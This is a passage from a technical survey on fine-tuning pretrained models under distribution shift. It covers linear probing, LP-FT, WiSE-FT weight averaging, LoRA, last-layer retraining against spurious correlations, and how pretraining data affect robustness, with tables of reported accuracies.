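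In the logistic-regression theorem, training doesn't change the component of the initial weights perpendicular to the training inputs, and that component alone determines the prediction for a perpendicular input. Here training also leaves the pretrained features of such an input unchanged, but it changes the head, which changes the prediction and can even improve it. A one-layer model that started with zero weights would end at (1, 0), so the fine-tuned network still gets from pretraining more than half of the weight that model is missing. Distortion makes full fine-tuning worse than linear probing on unfamiliar inputs, but not necessarily worse than training from scratch.

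### A lower bound on the error

Kumar and colleagues prove that, at every moment of fine-tuning,

√(OOD error) ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

where the OOD error is the mean squared error on the test inputs and w is the vector of true weights. The other terms are as follows.

- σ is the smallest mean square of the test inputs in any direction. It is large when the test inputs vary widely in every direction, including those missing from the training data.
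- θ is the largest angle between the directions that the pretrained features respond to and the directions missing from the training data. Its cosine is 0 if some combination of the features depends only on directions that the training data span.
- k is the number of features.
- φ measures how far the initial head v₀ is from the correct head v\*, through φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|.
- ε is the error in the pretrained features.

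In the two-dimensional example, with test inputs whose mean square is 1 in every direction, cos θ is 0.71, φ is 2, ‖w‖ is 1.41 and ε is 0. The bound is then 0.24, and the actual value at the end of training is 0.38. (The theorem requires at least one more input dimension, but adding one that the label ignores changes none of these numbers.)

The bound is positive only when the features are good. Worse features lower it, because an error in the features could cancel the error from fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues consider this cancellation unlikely but could not rule it out. A low bound also doesn't guarantee a good result. For example, a head that starts at −1.41 has φ = 0, yet the model ends up at (1, −1).

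They also prove that, under mild conditions, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning as the pretrained features approach the true ones. On ID data, fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are imperfect, because it can change them until some head fits the training data exactly. The proof for LP-FT covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone already has no OOD error. The evidence for LP-FT is therefore mainly experimental.

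### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten shifts, using networks pretrained with CLIP or contrastive methods. They chose the training settings by ID accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the ID average taken over six training sets.

| | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| OOD average, ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
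| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of broader classes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| FMoW, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Linear probing was less accurate than fine-tuning on ID data but more accurate on OOD data, on average, so the usual tendency of OOD accuracy to rise with ID accuracy cannot explain its OOD advantage. Fine-tuning was more accurate on only two shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 (71.5% against 69.7%). Both test sets closely imitate the original data, so the theory gives little reason to expect damage there.

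Linear probing's advantage over fine-tuning varies widely between shifts. It was 18 to 24 points on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A (photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies), which account for most of the average gap. On the other five large shifts, it averaged about 4 points. Fine-tuning also had lower ID accuracy on DomainNet, 84.5% against 89.4%, perhaps because the training set has only about 20,000 images. Distortion may therefore not be the only reason for the gap on DomainNet, which is the largest.

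To test the prediction about early stopping, Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the OOD test data itself. Even with this advantage, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% OOD accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. When they repeated the Living-17 comparison with a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning was more accurate on the new subtypes, 71% to 66%, as the theory predicts for poor features.

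The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but still almost 90% as far as the ID features, whereas the features of the theory's perpendicular inputs would not move at all. The distances also don't show whether the two groups moved in the same direction. LP-FT moved both groups about a twentieth as far (0.0011 and 0.0009), which fits the idea that features need to change less when the initial head is good.

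### Losses with frozen features

A model can lose accuracy under distribution shift even when its pretrained features are frozen, so feature distortion is not the only problem. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports an example with a large CLIP model. As a zero-shot classifier, which uses the class names as its head, the model had an accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet and an average of 73.3% across five shifted test sets. A new linear head on the same frozen features raised ImageNet accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the average under shift to 71.8%. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.2%.

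The features had not changed, so the new head must have caused the loss. In the theory of Kumar and colleagues, the training data vary in more directions than there are features, which is enough to determine the correct head when the features are perfect. Real networks have many features that ordinary photographs may hardly activate, and training on photographs does little to determine how the head should weight those features for a sculpture or a painting.

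Wortsman and colleagues address both kinds of loss with a method called WiSE-FT. They fine-tune the model and then average each parameter with its zero-shot value,

(1 − α) × zero-shot parameters + α × fine-tuned parameters

An α of 0.5 was close to optimal in many of the experiments. On six further shifts, including satellite images and camera traps, this value raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model and lowered accuracy on the original distribution by at most 0.3 points.

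If only the head was fine-tuned, averaging the two models' parameters is the same as averaging their outputs. It is surprising that averaging also works for whole networks, because averaging all the layers of two networks typically gives no better accuracy than a random network. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their parameters. Wortsman and colleagues leave the exact reason open.

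More recent results for a smaller CLIP model, in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), follow the pattern of the ten shifts (accuracy in per cent):

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.6 | 50.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 70.6 | 45.1 | 65.6 | 36.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 73.1 | 51.6 | 75.1 | 47.6 |

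Fine-tuning helps on ImageNet-V2, the near-copy, but hurts on the other three. Averaging recovers most of the loss. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) lists a similar gap between the two methods, with averages under shift of 59.1% and 64.4%, both taken from earlier papers.

However, fine-tuning can improve accuracy on datasets outside its training set. *The Geometry of Robustness* also reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's average accuracy on eight other datasets from 64.9% to 71.5%. This may be because ImageNet's thousand classes cover much of what those datasets require.

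*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of early and later checkpoints of language models fine-tuned on mathematics, to combine the varied answers of the early checkpoints with the higher single-attempt accuracy of the later ones. This is only indirect evidence about distribution shift.

The last layer may also be the wrong place to attach a new head. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained linear probes throughout pretrained vision transformers. When the new data differed strongly from the pretraining data, features from intermediate layers performed better than features from the final layers. A poor result from ordinary linear probing, which uses the last layer, therefore does not prove that the network lacks the necessary features.

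### Why a probed head protects the features

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extend the theory to classification with transformers. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network's output as a linear function of small changes in its parameters. One pass over the training data then changes the features of an input x by

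η × Σ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

where the sum runs over the training examples. K(x, xᵢ) measures how much a training step on xᵢ affects the features of x, V₀ is the initial head, and δᵢ is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. If the features are linear, K is zero for perpendicular inputs, which gives the result of Kumar and colleagues again.

A probed head makes the errors δᵢ small, so the features change less. Tomihari and Sato add that the larger head produced by probing also reduces feature changes. Increasing the weights keeps lowering the classification loss, and in linear probing only the head can grow. On RTE, a small dataset, probing increased the head's norm from 0.78 to 31, whereas full fine-tuning left it at 0.78. The features change in proportion to the size of the head, but their effect on the output grows with its square. A head twice as large therefore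 needs only half the change in features to produce the same change in output. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes.

Large heads also make a model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points after LP-FT and 53 after full fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points without changing the model's answers. The analysis assumes a single pass of training and small parameter changes, so it is less reliable for long fine-tuning runs.

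### When probing first is not enough

LP-FT tends to stay near the probed solution, so it can inherit the probe's reliance on simple features. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested this in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*. Each training image combined a CIFAR-10 picture, which determined the label, with a handwritten digit, which matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images. The test images combined STL-10 pictures with random digits, so a model that relied on the digit would mostly fail. The table gives percentage accuracy on these test images.

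| Method | Digit matches in 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 18.2 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| Linear probing | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| LP-FT | 84.2 | 78.1 | 75.5 |

Preserving the pretrained features protected considerably against the shortcut. With a 95% match, some further training of the features even helped. When the digit was nearly or completely reliable, the second stage of LP-FT slightly increased reliance on it, although differences of one or two points over three runs are weak evidence.

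Some tasks require the features to change more. When Trivedi and colleagues fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning had slightly higher average accuracy than LP-FT on the two OOD test sets (87.5% against 86.8%). It also did better on corrupted images and at recognizing images that belonged to no class. Kumar and colleagues had found LP-FT well ahead on the same two test sets, so which method does better apparently depends on details of training.

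Trivedi and colleagues then made the probing stage harder, for example by perturbing the features in the direction that most changed the head's predictions. Full fine-tuning from a head trained this way raised average OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 89.0%, but it made almost no difference on Living-17, where ordinary LP-FT changed the features very little. The modified versions distorted the features about as much as ordinary LP-FT, so the improvement probably came from the probe relying on better features.

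Another problem arises when the task requires a feature that pretraining did not supply. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that has already learned m features and must learn one more. Linear probing cannot add the missing feature, so it compensates by giving the existing ones incorrect weights. Once fine-tuning starts learning the new feature, those weights have to change again, and the old features change with them. In simulations with 20 known features, LP-FT only delayed the damage and ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning.

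They propose training the head much faster than the features. In the two-dimensional example, if the head learns c times as fast, the conserved quantity becomes v²/c − b₁². The model's second weight then ends at 0.87 for c = 10 and 0.98 for c = 100, compared with 0.62 at equal speeds. For their own model, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the old features stay fixed while the network learns the new one, in the limit where the head learns infinitely fast and the new feature's initial weight vector is very small. This requires a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, however many features the network already has, while learning everything from scratch would require at least on the order of m × d examples.

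In their simulations, the faster head and a penalty on moving the hidden weights away from their pretrained values both gave much lower test error than LP-FT, but needed more training. On Living-17, however, Kumar and colleagues had found that LP-FT did better than either method. The two results may be compatible, because the Living-17 animals come from ImageNet, which the network was pretrained on, and the task probably required few new features.

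The scale of the weights before pretraining also affects how easily features change. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple network in which each input dimension has its own path to the output. If the earlier layer starts with smaller weights than the later one, the network can both reuse and refine its pretrained features, which improves accuracy when the new task needs only some of them. The theory concerns accuracy on the fine-tuning task, so it does not show which starting scale is best under distribution shift.

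### Low-rank adapters

Developers often fine-tune a large model without changing all its parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix fixed, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning in 80 runs on satellite images and photographs of pets, using the same four learning rates for both methods. LoRA generally preserved substantially more of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100.

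At the same learning rate, however, LoRA and full fine-tuning do not produce the same amount of change. Tomihari and Sato prove that, for linear features in the kernel approximation, LoRA behaves much like full fine-tuning except that the effect of feature changes is multiplied by a constant, which depends on the rank of the thin matrices and the scale of their initial values. In one of their language experiments, feature changes accounted for about 20% of the initial change in output under full fine-tuning but only 0.04% under LoRA. LoRA may therefore preserve more because it changes the features less. Comparing runs with equal accuracy on the new task would better test whether it also changes them in a less harmful way.

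*LoRAtorio* (2025) argues that an adapter has almost no effect on inputs outside the subspace it has learned. This helps the image generators it studies, because their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs stays close to that of the original model. In a classifier with a new head, however, distortion arises precisely because features change for the training data but not for unfamiliar inputs, so the classifier still benefits from linear probing first. On RTE, Tomihari and Sato found that LoRA moved the features by an average distance of 10.6 when starting from an ordinary head and 4.6 when starting from a probed one.

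## Do core features survive training on spurious correlations?

When a classifier mistakes a dog on a sofa for a cat, its features may not represent the dog's shape at all, or they may represent it well while the head gives more weight to the sofa. Missing features call for training the whole network differently, but a developer can replace a bad head in minutes.

Shah and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits and vehicles, and the networks sorted the pairs by digit and ignored the vehicle. The networks may have lacked features for the vehicle, or they may have had those features but the head did not use them. The experiments measured only predictions, which would look the same in both cases.

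### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined the features directly. In the Waterbirds training set, only 240 of 4,795 images show a bird against the "wrong" background, such as a land bird over water. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of this set, then tested the networks on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, where a group is a combination of bird type and background.

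| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even a network that had only seen birds against their usual backgrounds could recognize the birds when the background was removed. Similarly, networks trained to name the background relied on the bird as a shortcut but still recognized backgrounds shown alone.

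These results suggest that the head is at fault. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) replaces it in four steps:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data with ERM, and discard its head.
2. From held-out examples with known groups, keep all of the smallest group and draw an equal number at random from each of the others.
3. Compute the frozen features of these examples and fit a new head by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
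4. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the ten heads.

The penalty matters because, on Waterbirds, the weights of 2,048 features are fit to about 500 images. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

In the earlier example, ERM gave shape a weight of 1.39 and setting a weight of 2.20. In balanced data, the setting predicts the label correctly half the time, so its ideal weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the weight on shape stays at 1.39. Balancing raises accuracy from 10% to 80% on the reversed pictures and lowers it from 90% to 80% on the ordinary ones.

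In the MultiNLI (MNLI) benchmark, where the model judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, negation words are a shortcut to the answer "contradiction". In CivilComments, where the model judges whether a comment is toxic, the shortcut is any mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Group DRO, the strongest earlier method, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group of examples has the highest loss, and it needs a group label for every training example.

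| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The gains are smaller on the two text datasets, where the experiments used BERT, and group DRO was still three points ahead of DFR on MultiNLI. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a later comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which DFR had the best average result among many methods on benchmarks where the shortcut was unknown.

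Retraining the head was less effective at reducing ImageNet networks' reliance on texture. On images whose shape and texture pointed to different classes, a standard ResNet-50 predicted the shape's class in 21.4% of cases. Retraining only its head on images with scrambled texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. In this case, the features themselves seem to favour texture.

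### Why a new head can be enough

Replacing the head works best if the core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the representation, because the head can then ignore one part without losing the other. On Waterbirds, the network's scores for an image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone, so the bird and background affected the prediction almost independently.

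Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, traced this separation to individual neurons. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten of these numbers and the shortcut was the product of four others. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. The 100 neurons of a two-layer network split into two groups. Some had large weights on the shortcut's four numbers and kept them throughout training, while others gradually developed large weights on the ten core numbers. Retraining the head improved robustness mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut neurons.

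The shortcut remained in the network's features even after the network had fully learned the core feature. It also slowed that learning, and simpler shortcuts slowed it more. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the training time rose sharply. Yet even with a 99% correlation, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

That last result depends on an unlimited supply of new examples, which Qiu and colleagues could generate. With a limited dataset, the delay led to worse performance. A network may therefore fail to represent a core feature simply because its training ended or its data ran out too early.

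### Robust training and ordinary features

If ERM already learns the core features, methods such as group DRO may succeed because they train a better head. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After DFR replaced both heads, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. With DFR heads, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets.

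The six datasets include satellite images and chest X-rays, which look very different from the photographs in ImageNet. A network cannot rely on its pretrained features alone for these images, so ERM must have learned much of what it needed from the biased data.

Izmailov and colleagues found that architecture and pretraining strategy strongly affected how well a new head could read the core features, more than the training method did. Strong regularization usually helped little. They reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds, 92% on CelebA and 50% on the satellite images of FMoW by fine-tuning ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, with ERM and then applying DFR.

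They also found that worst-group accuracy after DFR rose linearly with ID accuracy. Better pretraining can therefore help on biased data even when it doesn't make the original head less biased. This fits the results of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found that pretraining alone did little against bias but combined well with DFR on satellite images.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, make a similar claim about new domains. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on several domains with ERM, froze its features, and fitted a new head to data from both those domains and the test domain. They call this "cheating", because a real developer would have no labelled examples from the test domain. The new head outperformed the best existing methods by roughly 10–15%. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained on all the domains, although it did about 5% worse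 on a few.

To check whether any large set of features would allow this, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the same kind of head to features they had pretrained but not fine-tuned. The results were not reliably good, so fine-tuning had made the features more useful in the new domain.

This need not contradict the theory of feature distortion, which concerns a head trained on the fine-tuning data alone. Fine-tuning can change features so that such a head predicts poorly out of distribution, yet still preserve what a head trained on both photographs and sketches would need. Rosenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned on several domains at once, which leaves fewer directions unconstrained.

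Good features are of limited use without the right head for the new domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose DARE, a method intended to find one without test labels. It rescales each training domain's features so that all the domains have the same covariance, then fits a single head to the rescaled features. The head must also give every class equal probability at each domain's average features, so that a shift in the average does not change its predictions. For a new domain, DARE uses the average of the training domains' rescalings.

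In their model of distribution shift, this head has the lowest worst-case error when features can change freely in directions in which the training domains already differ, but only slightly in others. Varied training domains then help even if the features stay the same, because they show which directions the head should not rely on. In experiments on fine-tuned features, DARE matched or outperformed earlier methods.

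### Does ImageNet supply the core features?

Most of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned the core features before the biased training began. Kirichenko and colleagues compared networks with and without each stage of training. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training of the features | Waterbirds, original head | Waterbirds, DFR | CelebA, original head | CelebA, DFR |
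|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased data | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| Biased data only | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

On Waterbirds, the core features come mostly from ImageNet. Biased training adds about four points to what ImageNet features achieve alone, and a network trained without ImageNet does little better than guessing, even with a new head. On CelebA, a network trained from scratch comes within about three points of the pretrained one. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to training set size, since Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, too few to learn good features for birds.

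A smaller experiment supports the conclusion that pretraining isn't always necessary. A small network was trained from scratch on handwritten digits in five classes, each with its own typical colour. When the colour matched the class in 95% of the images, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. When it matched in 99.5%, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%. Without any correlation between colour and class, ordinary training reached 94.5%.

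The Waterbirds result is weak evidence that core features survive biased training in general, because it only shows that fine-tuning on 4,795 biased images does not destroy features the network had already learned from over a million other images. The results on CelebA and coloured digits are better evidence that a network can learn core features from biased data.

### When the core feature is the noisier one

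Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, identify a condition under which ERM learns core features poorly. In a simple version of their model, the label is y = x₁ + core noise, where x₁ is the core feature. During training, the spurious feature is x₂ = y + spurious noise. In the test, x₂ consists of the noise alone. If the two noises have standard deviations η_core and η_spu, the lowest training loss requires

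weight on x₁ = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

with the remaining weight on x₂. The network uses both features because each corrects some of the other's errors, and it relies more on the less noisy one.

Suppose that the network has room for only one feature. That feature is then this mixture of x₁ and x₂, and a new head can only multiply it by a constant. A larger constant restores more of x₁ but also amplifies the noise in x₂. If x₁ has variance 1, the best constant gives these mean squared errors:

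| Core noise | Spurious noise | Weight on x₁ | Test error with a new head | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to two-layer linear networks with more features. They prove that if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error with a new head after long training is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible error. This factor is 1.11 in the first row of the table. When the core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound on the error that can be many times the lowest possible error.

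Waterbirds is a favourable case, because the bird always matches the label, while the background fails to match it in 5% of the images. Ye and colleagues created harder cases by flipping some labels, then compared new heads on the pretrained features with new heads on features fine-tuned with ERM. With no flipped labels, fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 1.8 points. With 10% flipped, fine-tuning lowered it by 5.5 points. Fine-tuning was already harmful with 6% flipped, just above the 5% rate of mismatched backgrounds.

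The threshold was less exact on CelebA. In a version where gender did not match the label in 6% of cases, the benefit of fine-tuning shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 as label noise rose to 10%, but fine-tuning did not become harmful.

Their remedy keeps a compressed copy of the pretrained features frozen and fine-tunes a second copy beside it. On Waterbirds with 10% label noise, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4%, against 87.6% for ERM, both with new heads. The frozen features alone reached 93.1%. So when labels are unreliable, pretraining can protect core features best if those features are never fine-tuned on the biased labels.

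Kirichenko and colleagues got some better results than this theory suggests. They removed from CivilComments every non-toxic comment that mentioned a listed group and every toxic comment that mentioned none. Mentioning a group then predicted the label perfectly, whereas people's judgements of toxicity are presumably noisy. Worst-group accuracy was 8.4% with the original head, but a new head raised it to 66.5%, not far below the 70.1% achieved with features learned from the full dataset. The new head probably worked well because BERT had many pretrained features and trained on the comments for only five epochs, while the theorem describes what a linear network with few features learns in the long run.

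### Shortcuts that never fail

The hardest test of whether core features survive is to train a network from scratch on data where the shortcut is always right. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with the digit-and-vehicle images of Shah and colleagues, and added versions that pair the digit with a second digit or with clothing. When the first digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions. A new head recovered the second digit and the clothing well, but not the vehicle. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images, a new head also recovered the vehicle, almost as accurately as a network trained without digits. A few counterexamples therefore made a large difference, as they did for the language models of Tu and colleagues.

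Success with a new head doesn't always mean that the network learned the core feature from the biased data. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the shortcut digits alone, then fitted new heads to those networks' features of the full images. These heads recognized the second digit with 92.5% accuracy, the clothing with 92.1% and the vehicle with 61.4%. Networks trained with a perfect shortcut did no better on clothing and vehicles, so they had probably learned only edges and strokes that also happen to distinguish a coat from a dress. On the second digit, they reached about 99%, better than the control.

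Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, used a more revealing design with four classes. In training, the digit 1 appears only with automobiles and cats, and the digit 2 only with dogs and trucks, so the digit only narrows the choice to two classes. The test pairs each digit with all four classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column counts an answer as correct if it correctly identifies the image as a vehicle or an animal, even if the class is wrong.

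| Network | Exact class | Vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the digits | 49.24 | 96.83 |
| Same network after DFR | 68.12 | 97.55 |
| Trained on the pictures alone | 87.75 | 98.30 |

DFR closes about half of the gap in exact accuracy. Before DFR, the network labeled 99% of the dogs shown with a 1 as cats. These errors made sense given the digit, because cats were the only animals shown with a 1 in training.

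Dividing the two columns gives how often each network chose the correct class of the two when it was right about vehicle or animal. The network with a new head did so about 70% of the time, compared with 89% for the network trained on pictures alone and 50% for guessing. The features of the network with a new head distinguish vehicles from animals almost perfectly, but cats from dogs only weakly.

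This is what the training labels required. Once the digit had narrowed the choice, the network had to tell an automobile from a cat or a dog from a truck, but never a cat from a dog. Du apparently trained the network without pretraining, so it had no other way to learn that distinction. The theory of task coverage predicts the same gap. A new head also barely helped Behnia and colleagues' language models when each fact had appeared in only one template.

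### What the balanced data contribute

DFR needs group-labeled examples in which the shortcut fails, and it works less well when they come from the biased training set. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% with a new head fitted to a balanced part of the training set and 88.3% with one fitted to held-out data. The network has already trained on the rare examples in the training set, so their features no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group. When Kirichenko and colleagues left the rare group, blond men, out of the network's training and used them only to fit the head, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%.

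The balancing method matters too. Showing the rare examples more often, instead of discarding some of the common ones, gave only 67.7% on CelebA with the same held-out data.

The balanced set is also quite informative on its own. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an entire network pretrained on ImageNet on this set, without using the biased training set. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, each about four points below DFR. This agrees with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiment with 64 edited photographs.

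Kirichenko and colleagues defend the need for group labels by pointing out that nearly all competing methods use them too, at least to choose their settings. They also describe a later method that does not need the balanced set and instead gives more weight to held-out examples where the trained model has a high loss.

Other methods look for the rare examples early in training, assuming that a network learns the shortcut first and so gets these examples wrong. Qiu and colleagues constructed a case in which the network learns the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, which can make these methods fail completely.

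## Amount, variety and relevance of pretraining data

Retraining a model's head on a few hundred balanced images can correct errors it learned from thousands of biased ones, so the choice of examples can matter more than their number. Researchers disagree about whether this is also true of pretraining data. More diverse datasets are usually also larger and have different sources and labels, so comparing two existing datasets cannot separate the effects of these properties. Experiments that change one property and keep the others fixed are more informative.

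### Wildlife cameras

Ramanujan and colleagues ran such experiments on iWildCam, where models pretrained on ImageNet form a separate, higher line. They pretrained several standard architectures on altered versions of ImageNet and other datasets, mainly iNaturalist, then fine-tuned them on about 130,000 camera-trap photographs and compared the resulting lines.

| Property | Change | Effective robustness |
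|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Between 150,000 and 5,000 images from ImageNet or iNaturalist | Falls with size; 25,000 images still help clearly, 5,000 do not |
| Number of labels | 1,000 ImageNet classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | Falls slightly at 232 and again at 17; 5 labels still help |
| Meaning of labels | Only animals or only objects, about 600,000 images each | Same |
| Classes or images per class | Four times as many classes with a quarter of the images in each | Same |
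| Variety within classes | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each of 16 broad classes | Same |
| Source | iNaturalist instead of ImageNet | Same |
| Source | Computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | Much lower, but better than no pretraining |

Quantity had the largest effect, although 25,000 images, about a fifth of the fine-tuning set, were already enough for a clear gain.

The most surprising result is that pretraining on objects made an animal classifier as robust as pretraining on animals did. Some photographs of objects also show animals, but only 1.1% of a sample of ImageNet images had labels of both kinds. If coverage explains this gain, the pretraining data must cover something other than the animals, perhaps lighting, clutter and backgrounds.

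Coarser labels reduced robustness, as task coverage predicts, but pretraining with only five labels still helped. This suggests that fine distinctions between classes explain only part of the benefit on this task.

Quantity also mattered less than the kind of image. Natural-looking images gave much more robustness than ten times as many fractals. Images generated by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, worked about as well as photographs when there were 150,000 of each, but did slightly worse at 1.2 million. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that the generated images have more centred objects and less clutter than ImageNet's, so additional ones eventually add little variety.

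These experiments compare fitted lines, so they could miss small effects, and the results for one shift may not apply to another. On DomainNet, ImageNet pretraining made little difference to effective robustness for most pairs of domains. The clear exception was fine-tuning on infographics and testing on sketches. For that pair, merging the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 232 removed nearly all of the gain, but the same change hardly mattered for the camera traps. Pretraining on subsets of 25,000 to 150,000 images gave similar gains, all far smaller than the gain from the full dataset. Since ImageNet consists mainly of photographs, the gain on sketches is also evidence against the strict version of input coverage.

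### The source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in at least five ways that might explain its robustness. It trains on far more images, draws them from different sources, learns from captions, uses a contrastive loss, and uses text to name the classes at test time. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined each difference in turn in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

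"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" (Fang et al., 2022) tests whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness. Fang et al. found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained some networks on the images with this text and others on the same images with class labels. On most shifts, both kinds of network had roughly the same accuracy for a given ImageNet accuracy, well below CLIP's. Starting from CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

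They then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness without a language model. They pretrained a network on only the images in YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. For fine-tuning, they kept the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, and used that name as the label. The table compares the accuracy (in per cent) of this network with that of a CLIP model trained on the full set of images and captions.

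| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images only, then class labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The two had similar effective robustness. The wording of the class descriptions at test time did not explain CLIP's advantage either, and contrastive training on ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness. To rule out the number of images as the explanation, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets of a training set stay on the same line as models trained on the full set.

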